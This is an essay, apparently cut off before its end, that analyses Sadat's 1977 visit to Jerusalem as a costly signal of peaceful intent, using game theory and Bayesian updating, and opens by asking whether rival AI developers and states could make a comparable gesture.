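# Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem as a costly signal of peaceful intent, and whether AI rivals have a comparable gesture

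## Egypt and Israel in 1977, and the three days in Jerusalem

On 19 November 1977, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt flew to Israel while the two countries were still formally at war, and the next day he addressed its parliament, the Knesset, in Jerusalem. He was the first Arab head of state to visit Israel. Sixteen months later the two countries signed a peace treaty. Political scientists often use the visit as an example of a costly signal, an act that shows intent because a party with the opposite intent would lose too much by performing it. Rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem of making a claim of peaceful intent believable. The United States and China distrust each other's statements about AI, and so do the companies that build the most capable models. Whether any of them could make a similar gesture depends on why Sadat's worked, and the explanation starts with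 relations between Egypt and Israel before his visit.

### The conflict before 1977

Egypt and Israel had fought major wars in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. The territorial dispute of 1977 dated from the 1967 war. Israel attacked on 5 June 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran, and by the ceasefire of 10 June it had taken the Sinai peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria, as the history magazine Origins (2017) recounts. Israel also took East Jerusalem, where the Al-Aqsa mosque stands.

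Eight Arab heads of state met in Khartoum at the end of that August and agreed on "three noes": no peace, no recognition and no negotiations with Israel. They also agreed that all the Arab states shared the burden of regaining the lost lands, according to the United Nations' text of the *LAS Khartoum Resolution* (1967). A government that made its own settlement with Israel would therefore break with its allies as well as its own policy.

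Before 1977 every Arab state refused to recognise Israel, that is, to accept that it existed legitimately. *The Visit* (Gallegos Dupuis, 2015) describes a deadlock in which the Arab governments wanted Israel to withdraw before they would recognise it even tacitly, while Israel wanted explicit recognition in return for a partial withdrawal. In November 1967 the UN Security Council tried to combine the two demands in Resolution 242, which called for Israeli withdrawal from "territories occupied" in the war and for respect for the sovereignty of every state in the area. Israel had refused to accept the wording "the territories", and afterwards it held that the resolution did not oblige it to leave all of them. Non-recognition extended beyond law to daily conduct, so that Egyptian and Israeli delegates sat in the same international conferences without greeting each other, and Egypt would negotiate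 only through a mediator who met each side separately.

Sadat became president in 1970, when Gamal Abdel Nasser died. According to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, he proposed in February 1971 to reopen the Suez Canal if Israeli forces pulled back from its east bank, and indicated that he would renounce all claims of belligerency if they withdrew to the international border. In 1972 he expelled Egypt's Soviet military advisers. In February 1973 his national security adviser told Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's adviser, that Egypt would sign a separate peace with Israel but would not normalize relations until Israel had left all the territory it took in 1967. Israel responded haltingly, and the United States did not press it. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked. The Egyptian army crossed the canal, and Israeli forces later crossed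 it in the other direction. Israel won the war, but the fighting shook its reputation for invincibility and left Israelis with a fresh memory of Sadat taking them by surprise.

Kissinger then negotiated two limited agreements that separated the armies in Sinai. Under the first, of January 1974, Israel withdrew from the western bank of the canal and Egypt reduced its troops on the eastern bank. Under the second, of September 1975, Israel gave up the Abu Rudeis oil fields and the Mitla and Gidi passes, and both sides accepted a buffer zone under UN monitors, according to the Center for Israel Education. Israel still held most of Sinai, and neither agreement obliged Egypt to accept it as a legitimate neighbour.

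Jimmy Carter, who became president of the United States in January 1977, wanted a comprehensive settlement. He hoped to reach it through the Geneva conference, a meeting of Israel and its neighbours under American and Soviet sponsorship that had first met after the 1973 war. By the autumn the parties were stuck on procedure, above all on who should speak for the Palestinians. An American working paper on the arrangements excluded the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), as Shoufani (1978) notes in *The Reaction in Israel to the Sadat Initiative*, a survey of the Israeli press. On 21 October Carter sent Sadat a handwritten appeal for help. Gallegos Dupuis cites the historian William Quandt's view that Carter was in effect asking for a bold move. The extracts printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* support a narrower reading, that Carter wanted Sadat to endorse the American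 approach publicly and early so that everyone could get to Geneva.

Menachem Begin had become Israel's prime minister in June. He led the right-wing Likud party, had once been a commander in the Jewish underground against British rule, and had lost his parents and elder brother in the Holocaust. His foreign minister was Moshe Dayan, the general who had been defence minister in the wars of 1967 and 1973, and his defence minister was Ezer Weizman, a former commander of the air force. When Begin presented his government to the Knesset on 20 June, he called on the Arab rulers to meet him and discuss peace, according to the Israel State Archives' *No More War* (2017). Israeli and Egyptian envoys had met secretly in Morocco in September.

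### From the offer to the arrival

Sadat made his offer on 9 November, in a speech of two hours and twenty minutes that opened a new session of the Egyptian parliament. He spent an hour and a half of it on domestic affairs. The American embassy's report, the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, says he improvised his most dramatic announcements, inserting them into a prepared text. Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the PLO, sat in the hall between the Egyptian vice-president and the prime minister. Sadat complained that Israel was using procedure to provoke the Arabs into staying away from Geneva, and declared that he would accept any procedure. He then said, in his *Speech to the Egyptian Parliament* (1977), that he would go to the ends of the earth to save one of his soldiers from a wound, and even "to their house, to the Knesset itself",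 and the members applauded.

Hardly anyone believed Sadat's offer to go to the Knesset. Gallegos Dupuis reports that even the Egyptian parliamentarians and Arafat thought it an empty gesture. In Israel, Shoufani writes, high officials joked about it and considered it purely rhetorical. The newspaper *Haaretz* compared such a visit to the coming of the Messiah and warned that Sadat might be outmanoeuvring Israel in a contest for American opinion. The speech gave grounds for that suspicion. Sadat made the offer while attacking Israeli "hysteria", and the embassy's summary was that he was ready to go to the Knesset to insist on withdrawal and Palestinian rights. He had not committed to a date, and nobody had invited him.

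Begin replied on 11 November in a broadcast to the Egyptian people. In the text in the United Nations' *The Situation in the Middle East* (1977), he proposed a "silent oath" between the two peoples: "no wars, no more bloodshed and no more threats". He said it would be a pleasure to receive Sadat, offered to go to Cairo himself, and quoted the Koran in support of the Jewish right to the land. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1977) of 12 November judged the broadcast "almost certainly an attempt to wrest the propaganda initiative" from Sadat, and reported that the Israelis saw Sadat's offer as the latest of many clever public relations gambits. Egypt called the broadcast unsuccessful because Begin had spoken to Egypt alone, and an official spokesman suggested that he was trying to split Egypt from the other Arab states.

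Sadat repeated the offer to a visiting group of US members of Congress on 12 November. Two days later he told CBS that he would come at short notice if he received a proper invitation, and Begin told CBS in a separate interview that he would send one. On 15 November the Knesset overwhelmingly approved the invitation, with only the three Communist members abstaining, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Knesset Overwhelmingly Approves Begin's Invitation to Sadat*. On the same day a newspaper published a warning from the Israeli chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, that the offer might be cover for a surprise attack like the one in 1973.

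Israel and Egypt had no diplomatic channel, so Begin gave his invitation to Sadat to the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, for delivery through the embassy in Cairo. In the *Letter of Invitation to Anwar Sadat* (1977), Begin promised that Sadat could address the Knesset and meet with government and opposition parties. He suggested 21 November, in which case he would postpone an official visit to London, or any day from the 24th, but Sadat came earlier.

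Sadat's aircraft landed at Ben Gurion airport on the evening of Saturday 19 November. Sharpshooters waited on the rooftops in case gunmen came out of the plane instead of the president. Sadat then received the full ceremony that states at peace give one another: a 21-gun salute, both anthems and a guard of honour from the army that Egypt had fought four years before. The military band had no sheet music for the Egyptian anthem and had learned it from Cairo radio.

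On Sunday morning, during the Muslim feast of the sacrifice, Sadat prayed at Al-Aqsa and visited the Church of the Holy Sepulchre. He went with Begin to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, and laid a wreath for Israel's fallen soldiers, many of whom had died fighting Egypt. An Israeli official who helped plan the visit, quoted by Gallegos Dupuis, recalled that his colleagues had laughed when someone proposed Yad Vashem and again at the wreath. They sent both suggestions to Cairo more or less out of curiosity, and Sadat accepted them.

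### What Sadat granted and what he demanded

The standard English text of the two Knesset speeches, the *Transcripts of Anwar el-Sadat and Menahem Begin Addresses to the Israeli Parliament* (1977), comes from simultaneous interpretation, so individual words in it are not very reliable, but the two leaders' positions are clear enough. Sadat began with other people's doubts about him. He told the members that some people had interpreted his decision to come as camouflage for a new war. He said he had consulted no other Arab head of state and knew he was taking a great risk.

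He then announced the end of Egypt's policy of non-recognition. Egypt had rejected Israel and refused to meet Israelis anywhere, he said, but now "we welcome you among us with full security and safety". He called Israel a fait accompli that the world recognised and whose security the two superpowers had undertaken to protect. He offered to accept any international guarantees Israel wanted, provided Egypt received the same. He estimated that suspicion between the two peoples, which he called a psychological barrier, made up 70 per cent of the problem, and he asked the Israelis to help him remove it.

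On its own, "fait accompli" is a grudging phrase, since one can tolerate a fact without thinking it legitimate. Sadat went further by welcoming Israel, and by doing so in the Knesset. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1977) reported on 21 November that he wanted his very presence there to demonstrate his acceptance of Israel. This was still not legal recognition, since he offered no exchange of ambassadors and welcomed Israel only within its borders from before the 1967 war.

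Newspapers around the world reported that Sadat had promised "no more war", but the phrase does not appear in the transcript of his speech. In the speech, he asked Israelis to tell their sons that "those wars were the last of wars". "No more war" echoes Begin's broadcast of 11 November, and Begin emphasized the phrase most afterwards. Sadat did use it in private, according to Weizman's account to his fellow ministers, quoted by the Israel State Archives (2017): "Believe me, no more war. I am a man of my word."

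Sadat also stated his demands plainly. He said Israel must withdraw completely from the territories it had occupied in 1967, including Arab Jerusalem. He refused to put this as a request, because he considered the land not open to bargaining or even to argument. He called the Palestinian cause the crux of the problem and said the Palestinians must have a state. He said he had not come for a separate agreement between Egypt and Israel, and he also rejected a third disengagement agreement and a partial peace that ended belligerency but put off everything else. His reason was that even a peace between Israel and all the states on its borders would not last without a just solution for the Palestinians.

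Near the end he set out the peace agreement that he hoped to see signed at Geneva, in five points:

1. an end to the occupation of the territories taken in 1967;
2. self-determination for the Palestinians, including their right to a state;
3. the right of every state in the area to live in peace within secure and guaranteed boundaries;
4. relations between the states according to the UN Charter, without the use of force;
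5. an end to the state of belligerency.

Israel had wanted the last three of these since 1948. In return, Sadat demanded the first two, and he had not softened those demands. The CIA's analysts found no departure from Egypt's known positions and no new ideas on how to negotiate. They did notice that he never named the PLO, whose chairman had been his guest of honour eleven days earlier. Shoufani cites an Israeli newspaper report that Dayan had suggested leaving it out to the acting Egyptian foreign minister, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, on the drive from the airport.

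### Begin's reply

Begin praised Sadat's courage and then gave Israel's account of the history. Israel had offered its neighbours peace in 1948, he said, and they had attacked it a day after its independence. Sadat had spoken of a national home on land that did not all belong to the Jews. Begin answered that they had taken no foreign land and had returned to their homeland. He spoke at length of the Holocaust, when no one had come to save the Jews, and of his generation's vow never to put the nation in such danger again.

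Begin proposed a full peace treaty, with embassies in both capitals and economic cooperation. He invited King Hussein of Jordan to talks and renewed his invitation to the president of Syria. His only comment on borders was that Sadat had known before he came that Israel disagreed with him. He promised free access to the holy places in Jerusalem. He did not answer the demand for a Palestinian state, and he referred to the Palestinians only as the Arabs of the Land of Israel, though he invited their spokesmen to talks as well.

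Begin came closest to an opening when he said that everything was negotiable. The CIA's analysts pointed out that this was Israel's standard position. It also conflicted with Sadat's main point, that withdrawal was a principle and only its details were negotiable. To Begin, excluding withdrawal from the negotiations meant setting a condition, which neither side could do. His only immediate concession was to allow Egyptian citizens free entry, without conditions. Shoufani, who wrote as head of Israeli studies at the Institute for Palestine Studies and was a critic of Begin's government, counted no other concession. The CIA, which had no such stake, also found no hint of greater Israeli flexibility. Part of the explanation lay in the cabinet, where even Yigael Yadin, Begin's more moderate coalition partner, reported a consensus against a Palestinian state, according to JTA's *Dmc, Aguda Urge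 Compromise* (1977).

### The press conference of 21 November

On Monday, after Sadat had met the parties of the Knesset, the two leaders spoke to reporters together. Begin read out an agreed communiqué, which appears with the rest of the exchange in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1977). In it, the Israeli government proposed further dialogue, leading to peace treaties at Geneva with all the neighbouring Arab states. It did not include any terms or a timetable.

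The questions showed how little else they had settled. Sadat said they agreed on the principle of security but differed on its meaning. He did not accept that Israel needed land for security. A few kilometres here or there gave none, he said, and "the intention is what provides security". When asked about giving up territory, he replied that "our land is sacred", and Begin said he could now say the same of his. Sadat conceded that Begin had a right to speak in Cairo in return, but they had agreed to postpone that visit for reasons neither gave.

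Sadat went further on war than he had in his speech. A reporter reminded him that he had often threatened to recover the territories by force if diplomacy failed, and asked whether he now withdrew the threat. Sadat answered that, whatever happened, the two countries should settle it by talks rather than war, and immediately added that he expected the Geneva conference to lead to the withdrawal. Begin called the pledge of no more war a great moral achievement. When another reporter asked whether each was now convinced that the other sincerely wanted peace, both said yes.

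Someone also asked Begin whether he had given Sadat enough to take home, given the risks Sadat had taken. Begin replied that it was not a matter of compensation and that the point of the visit had been to start a serious direct dialogue. Sadat evidently thought Israel owed him something in return. In his closing words he thanked the Israeli people for their welcome and spoke of a great need for "hard and drastic decision". He said he had done his share by coming and would now look to Begin and the Knesset for theirs.

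## What makes a gesture of peace believable

Begin told reporters on 21 November that he believed Sadat wanted peace. Israelis who were less sure could not rely on Sadat's words, because he would say he wanted peace whether he meant it or was trying to get Israel to lower its guard before another attack. Political scientists call these the peaceful and deceiving types of sender, and an observer cannot see which type he faces. He learns something only from an act that a peaceful Egypt would be much more likely to perform than a deceiving one.

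The credibility of a costly signal depends on how much the act would hurt a leader who was only pretending to want peace. An act can therefore hurt its sender badly without showing that he is sincere. For example, Sadat gave up military help when he expelled his Soviet advisers in 1972, but a leader preparing for war might have had his own reasons to do that, and Sadat went to war the next year.

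### Talk, concessions, symbols and commitments

The American political scientist Robert Jervis drew an early version of the distinction in 1970, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals that an actor can send "on the cheap" from indices, which are too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. The terms have since changed, and what is now called a costly signal is close to Jervis's index. His cheap signal is close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is sincere.

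Cheap talk can sometimes carry information. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager models a state that knows a threat may damage its whole relationship with a rival. A state that cares little about the issue then has a reason not to make the threat, so making it is evidence that the state cares. Friendly words don't carry that risk with the rival, but they may damage the speaker's relations with his allies, and Egypt had allies who had sworn never to recognise Israel.

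A concession gives the rival something it wants. Begin's decision to admit Egyptian citizens without conditions was a concession, but he gave up so little that it revealed little about him. Sadat's visit was partly a concession too, since Israel wanted recognition and Egypt had been withholding it to use in bargaining. A symbol is an act whose meaning both sides understand, and it may require no sacrifice. Israel gave up almost nothing by firing a 21-gun salute at Ben Gurion airport, but the salute showed Egyptians that Israel was receiving their president as the head of a legitimate state.

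Binding commitments are the easiest of these to confuse with signals, because they too make promises believable. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can make its promises believable by tying its own hands. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea through American alliances. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling. A signal reveals what the sender already wants, whereas a commitment changes what will be worthwhile for him to do later, whatever he wants.

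Zeev Maoz and Dan Felsenthal studied commitments of this sort in 1987, using games in which two players each have two choices. *2 x 2 Games of Commitment in World Politics* (Reisinger, 1989) lists the features their three games share: only one player has a reason to commit, he commits to a move he would otherwise never choose, and both players gain. The dispute over Sinai can be modeled as a game with these features. The payoffs below are invented, with 4 as each side's best result and 1 as its worst.

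| | Israel withdraws | Israel stays |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt keeps the peace | Egypt 3, Israel 4 | Egypt 1, Israel 3 |
| Egypt attacks when it can | Egypt 4, Israel 1 | Egypt 2, Israel 2 |

Whatever Israel does, Egypt does better by attacking. Israel can see this, so it stays, and each side gets 2. If Egypt can make it impossible for itself to attack, Israel withdraws, and the payoffs rise to 3 and 4. The game assumes that Egypt is a deceiver and that Israel knows it, but the commitment still works because Israel no longer depends on Egypt's good intentions. Reisinger added nine more games, bringing the total to twelve, and found that such commitments can also do harm. In nine of the twelve, each player wants to be the only one to commit, and if both commit, they end up worse off than if neither had.

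### When the sender pays

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, sorted costly signals by when the leader bears the cost. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which requires spending money at once. Or he can tie his hands by speaking so publicly that audiences at home will punish him if he fails to follow through. Fearon was mainly concerned with threats, where the doubt is whether a state will fight. With a promise of peace, the doubt is whether it will refrain from fighting. In Sadat's case, the sunk cost is the harm he suffered by making the journey at all, and tying hands means making a later return to war more damaging for him.

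Most real acts both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev, a political scientist who works on coercion, argues that military moves do both, and so did the visit to Jerusalem. Sadat put himself in danger by getting off the aircraft, and he made a pledge in front of the world that he would have had to break if he later turned away from peace.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) identifies two further kinds of cost by separating when the sender incurs a cost from whether it depends on what he does afterwards. Instalment costs arise in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base built abroad to show that a state will defend an ally. Reducible costs have already been incurred, but the sender can offset them by keeping his word. Years of hostility from Egypt's allies would be an instalment cost of the visit. If peace later brought Egypt its land back, that gain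 would offset part of the visit's cost, and Sadat could obtain it only by going through with the peace.

Quek also tested how people react to each kind. With sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a low-cost signal was no more credible than one with no cost, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, however, helped even when they were low. If governments react as Quek's participants did, a modest sacrifice may not make a peacemaker more credible.

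### The separating condition

The argument so far fits in one line. Let q be the chance that the rival answers the gesture in the way the sender hopes, C the cost of making it, Gp what a peaceful sender gains from the answer and Gd what a deceiving sender gains. The gesture separates the two types when

q·Gp ≥ C > q·Gd.

The left half means that a peaceful sender expects to gain at least as much as he loses by making the gesture, so he makes it. The right half means that a deceiver expects to lose more than he gains, so he doesn't. If both halves hold, an observer who sees the gesture can be sure that the sender is peaceful.

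Dividing through by the gains gives C/Gp ≤ q < C/Gd, so the rival's reputation matters as much as C. With invented values of 10 for Gp, 4 for Gd and 3 for C, the gesture separates peaceful senders from deceivers only if q is at least 0.30 and below 0.75. Below 0.30, even a peaceful sender doesn't make the gesture, because an answer is too unlikely. At 0.75 and above, a deceiver has no reason to hold back, so a country known for rewarding every friendly gesture attracts insincere ones.

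The condition can hold only if Gp is larger than Gd, and Israelis had good reason to doubt this in 1977. If Israel responded to the visit by leaving Sinai, a peaceful Egypt would regain its land, while a deceptive Egypt would gain both the land and a better position from which to start the next war. If a deceiver would gain more than a peaceful state, no gesture that is equally damaging to both can distinguish them.

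However, the same gesture can take more from a deceiver than from a peaceful sender. Suppose that making the gesture brings a sunk loss S, and going back to war afterward brings a penalty R. A peaceful sender expects to lose only S, because he does not mean to fight, while a deceiver expects to lose S + R. Only the peaceful sender then makes the gesture when q·Gp ≥ S and S + R > q·Gd. This is possible even if Gd is larger than Gp, provided that someone will actually impose the penalty. The sunk loss can also be larger for a deceiver. A leader who plans another war needs his allies for it, so a gesture that drives them away hurts him more than it hurts a leader who has finished with war.

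Andrew Kydd based his theory of reassurance, which concerns how to persuade a rival that one does not mean to attack or exploit it, on a difference of this kind. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate his model with numbers. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, see the result, and then play again for higher stakes. A player of either type, peaceful or hostile, loses 1 if the other exploits his cooperation, and both players get 0 if both defect. A peaceful player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and only 1 from exploiting the other, while for a hostile player these figures are reversed. A hostile player who cooperates therefore gives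 up a gain from cheating that a peaceful player would not have.

The model was a reply to offensive realists, scholars who think that states must assume the worst about one another. They hold that a reassuring gesture is either so risky that frightened peaceful states will not make it or so safe that hostile states will make it too. Kydd argues that some level of first-round stakes always avoids both problems, however low the initial trust. The model's payoffs support him, but the range of suitable stakes can be very narrow. If each player gives the other a 0.20 chance of being peaceful, the first round separates peaceful players from hostile ones when its stakes are more than 40 per cent and up to about 67 per cent of those in the second. At a chance of 0.05, the range is only 10 to about 11 per cent, and no government can measure the stakes of a negotiation that precisely.

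When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, cooperation between peaceful players was easiest at intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted, but the effect was much smaller than he had predicted. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain about each other's intentions, and pairs of peaceful players often ended up in conflict. Low initial trust made these problems worse, although Kydd had argued that it need not.

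Kydd's reasoning supports starting small, as in graduated reciprocation, a method of reducing tension through a series of small announced steps. Quek's results support starting with a larger gesture, since his participants ignored most small costs. Sadat's choice of one large gesture makes more sense if Israelis responded to small costs as Quek's participants did.

### How far one visit should move a belief

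A gesture rarely separates peaceful leaders from deceivers completely. A deceiver may make it because he is reckless or misjudges how much he stands to lose, and a peaceful leader may lose his nerve and not make it. The observer therefore has to assign probabilities to his beliefs and change them after new evidence, which is called updating.

In an example with invented numbers, an Israeli thinks before the visit that Egypt has a 0.20 probability of being peaceful. He thinks a peaceful Egypt would send its president to Jerusalem with probability 0.50, and a deceiving Egypt with probability 0.05. The probability that Egypt is peaceful and the visit happens is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The probability that Egypt is deceiving and the visit happens is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Once the visit has happened, only these two cases remain, so the probability that Egypt is peaceful rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04),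 or about 0.71.

If the Israeli instead thinks a deceiver would go with a probability of 0.30, the second product becomes 0.24, and his belief rises only to 0.10 / 0.34, or about 0.29. Sadat does the same thing in both cases, but the observer has a different opinion of how likely a deceiver would be to do it. Arguments about the visit should focus on that probability. A general who remembered the surprise attack of 1973 could accept every fact about the trip and still estimate the probability at 0.30.

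The result also depends on the starting estimate. An Israeli who began with a 0.05 probability that Egypt wanted peace and used the more favourable chances would end at about 0.34, still thinking deception more likely than not. If Sadat had stayed in Cairo, the Israeli who began at 0.20 should have lowered his estimate to about 0.12, because he had thought there was an even chance that a peaceful Egypt would send Sadat.

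All this assumes that senders weigh costs and that receivers weigh evidence. *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, an article in *International Security*, bears on the first assumption. It explains Sadat's decision by prospect theory, the psychological finding that people who see themselves as losing will take gambles they would otherwise refuse. A deceiver who felt cornered might gamble too, so an observer who assumes that all senders calculate coolly will underestimate how likely a deceiver is to make such a gesture.

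Two studies suggest that observers often change their minds less than the arithmetic implies they should, especially the suspicious ones whom a peacemaker most needs to reach. *Price of Peace* (2020), a study of how people respond to costly signals, found that the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals drove opinions further apart. In *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment on Americans, Kim found that people took another state's aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but doubted its conciliatory ones.

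### The same speech in Cairo, the same visit in secret

If Sadat had delivered the same speech to the Egyptian parliament instead of the Knesset, it would not have been pure cheap talk. Telling Egyptian deputies that Egypt welcomed Israel would have publicly broken the Khartoum policy, and his allies would have heard it. Yoder and Haynes include, among the signals that scholars think credible, a leader's statement of peaceful aims to a home audience that would punish him for abandoning them. Egyptians in 1977 were probably not such an audience. Many of them might have forgiven a president who returned to the struggle for Sinai, and some would have applauded. The penalty R would therefore have been small at home, and a larger one would have had to come from elsewhere, above all from Washington.

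A speech in Cairo would also have left Sadat room to retreat. He could have said later that his acceptance of the facts was only tactical, or that foreigners had misheard the Arabic. Israeli officials joked about his speech of 9 November, which suggests that they would not have taken a speech in Cairo seriously either, though the one he gave on 9 November was harsher.

Had Sadat visited Jerusalem in secret, he would have faced a public reaction only if the visit leaked. Quek similarly argues that mobilisation exposes a leader to domestic and international audiences unless it is perfectly secret. If λ is the chance of a leak, secrecy reduces the expected political cost from C to λ·C, and a careful deceiver can keep λ low. Secrecy protected the envoys who met in Morocco in September 1977 in this way.

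A secret visit would still have been useful to Begin. He could have questioned Sadat in person, and Israel could have ruined Sadat at any time by revealing the meeting. Sadat's willingness to take that risk would have been some evidence of sincerity, since a deceiver might have avoided it. But only Begin and a few others would have had this evidence, and they could not have shown it to Israeli voters without ruining the man they were negotiating with.

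### The offer of February 1971

The third comparison is with an offer Sadat actually made, on 4 February 1971, to reopen the Suez Canal if Israel pulled back from the east bank. In *Statement by President Anwar el-Sadat before the National Assembly* (1971), Sadat gave Israel until 7 March, when his cease-fire would end, to begin withdrawing as the first step in a timetable for carrying out Resolution 242. The introduction to Meir's *Statement to the Knesset by Prime Minister Meir on the Interim Agreement* (1971) traces the idea to Israeli and American discussions over the previous two years.

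Four days later Gunnar Jarring, the Swedish diplomat serving as the UN secretary-general's envoy, asked Israel to promise to withdraw from Egyptian territory to the old international border and, in parallel, asked Egypt to promise a peace agreement. The United Nations' *Mideast situation/Special Representative’s activities (Jarring), aide-memoire to Israel, UAR*, the secretary-general's report on the talks, records that Egypt accepted on 15 February. Egypt said it would end belligerency and acknowledge Israel's sovereignty if Israel left Sinai and Gaza and agreed to a just settlement for the refugees. The reply, as the report summarizes it, does not demand a Palestinian state, so on paper Sadat asked for less in 1971 than he did in the Knesset.

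The canal proposal did not persuade Israeli leaders. Golda Meir, the prime minister, thought it was meant to gain a strategic advantage without any progress towards peace, according to JTA's *Door Left Open for Further Study of Sadat Plan*. Begin, then in opposition, called it an "ultimatum" and wanted it rejected outright. An Israeli source quoted in JTA's *Jarring Move Continues to Agitate Israeli Leaders* complained that with Sadat "every demand leaves an opening for a new demand".

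The separating condition explains much of this. An army that planned to cross the canal would have welcomed an Israeli withdrawal from the opposite bank, so the proposal was at least as attractive to a deceiver as to a peacemaker. Egypt also gave up very little in advance. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported at the time that the Egyptian ambassador to the United Nations had said the peace offer was conditional and would lapse without a positive Israeli reply. If Israel refused, Egypt would have lost little more than some standing with its allies. The only part of the plan that tied Sadat's hands was the canal, since a new war would have stopped the revenue from a working canal. In 1977, by contrast, Sadat accepted losses before Israel had given him anything.

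The way Sadat presented the offer weakened its effect further. He made it in a speech that called Israel "the enemy" and told the deputies that "the decisive factor is our force alone". When Israel answered the Egyptian note on 26 February, Egypt objected that Israel should not have replied to a document addressed to Jarring. On 7 March, a few days after a trip to Moscow, Sadat refused to prolong the cease-fire but continued diplomacy, according to the notes to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Interests Section*.

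Territory was an obstacle as well as disbelief. In its note, Israel welcomed Egypt's readiness for a peace agreement but said it would not return to the pre-June 1967 lines. Abba Eban, the foreign minister, called Israel's note more constructive than Egypt's, JTA's *Eban* reports. The secretary-general praised Egypt's reply and asked Israel to reconsider. A government that means to keep part of Sinai will refuse even an honest offer, so no signal of sincerity can change its answer.

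Historians still disagree about which obstacle mattered more. Indiana University Press' *Expanded Endnotes Chapter 1* surveys the literature. Henry Kissinger did not find Sadat's gestures clear enough to be a serious overture. Norman Finkelstein argues that Egypt urgently wanted a negotiated peace and that Israel rejected it. Mordechai Gazit, who ran Meir's office, denies that Sadat was ready for peace before the 1973 war. Yitzhak Rabin looked back bitterly in 1994 on the lives that a better answer might have saved.

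The episode is therefore only suggestive evidence for the theory at best, because a war, a new Israeli government and a new American president all came between Sadat's 1971 and 1977 offers. The closest comparison is Begin, who wanted to reject Sadat's terms outright in 1971 but invited him to Jerusalem in 1977, when the terms were no softer. However, Begin had also gone from being in opposition to being prime minister in that time.

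### What a symbol adds to a cost

A believable gesture of peace has to show what a leader wants as well as how badly he wants it. If Sadat had publicly burned a large sum of money, the economists' textbook case of a pure sunk cost, Israelis would have seen that he wanted something badly but would have had to guess what it was.

Kissinger had found the overtures of 1971 unclear, but few people said that of Sadat's visit. Egyptian delegates would not even greet Israelis, so everyone understood what it meant for their president to review an Israeli guard of honour and speak in the Knesset. Clarity matters because observers are selective about evidence. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests shape which indicators people find credible, so political leaders and intelligence services may judge the same adversary by different evidence. The people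 a costly signal is meant to persuade may never notice it if it is buried in a budget or a diplomatic note.

Publicity also made it more damaging for Sadat to go back on the gesture. Israelis, Egyptians and Americans had all watched the same event, and knew that the others had watched it, so he could not tell each audience a different story.

The visit also addressed many Israelis' fear that the Arab states rejected Israel's existence and would treat any settlement as a pause in the conflict. Sadat's journey to Jerusalem contradicted that belief in a way that a gift of money or oil would not have. Laying a wreath for Israel's fallen soldiers demanded less of Sadat than the journey did, but it would have been hard for someone who thought those soldiers had died defending an illegitimate state.

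Ismail Fahmy, the Egyptian foreign minister who resigned over the visit, rejected this kind of reasoning. In a 1979 interview quoted in the endnotes, he said that politicians are not psychiatrists and that Israel could not risk its national security for a psychological effect. He was right that the visit did nothing about Egypt's tanks. An Israeli could be persuaded that Sadat had accepted Israel and still worry just as much about what an Egyptian army back in Sinai might do under Sadat's successor.

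Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, modelled that second worry, one state's fear of the strength another is about to gain. In his model sunk costs are useless, because a state that is sincere now may still be tempted to use its new strength later. Promises that an audience will enforce can help, as can limits on how much strength the state gains. Jarring's 1971 request had already paired an Israeli withdrawal with demilitarized zones, and a visit could not replace those zones.

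## What Sadat risked and what he paid

In November 1977, Israelis could weigh only the dangers to Sadat that they could see at the time, including the chance that someone would kill him. Islamist gunmen shot him dead in October 1981, and people often describe his death as a consequence of the visit to Jerusalem. What he suffered later helps to show whether the dangers were real, but some of it followed the 1979 peace treaty rather than the visit, and some of it had other causes as well.

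How much Sadat risked also depended on what he already knew. If Israel had privately promised him Sinai, he went expecting to get it, and a leader who was only pretending to want peace would have gone too.

### What Sadat knew before he went

Egyptian and Israeli officials held secret talks at least three times in 1977, with Moroccan and Romanian help, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Moshe Dayan and Hassan Tuhami*. In a talk printed in Alterman's *Sadat and His Legacy* (1998), Begin's aide Eliahu Ben Elissar recalled that within six weeks of taking office, Begin told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to meet an envoy of Sadat's.

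Romania's president, Nicolae Ceausescu, was on good terms with both Begin and Sadat. According to the Israel State Archives, Begin told his cabinet on 4 September about a conversation with Ceausescu and a message in which Sadat agreed to a meeting of representatives. Ceausescu had also assured Sadat that Begin was a "strong man" who was serious about peace. Kassem (2010), in *The Foreign Policy of Anwar Sadat*, a thesis based largely on American and British archives, writes that Sadat had little other evidence of how Israel would respond.

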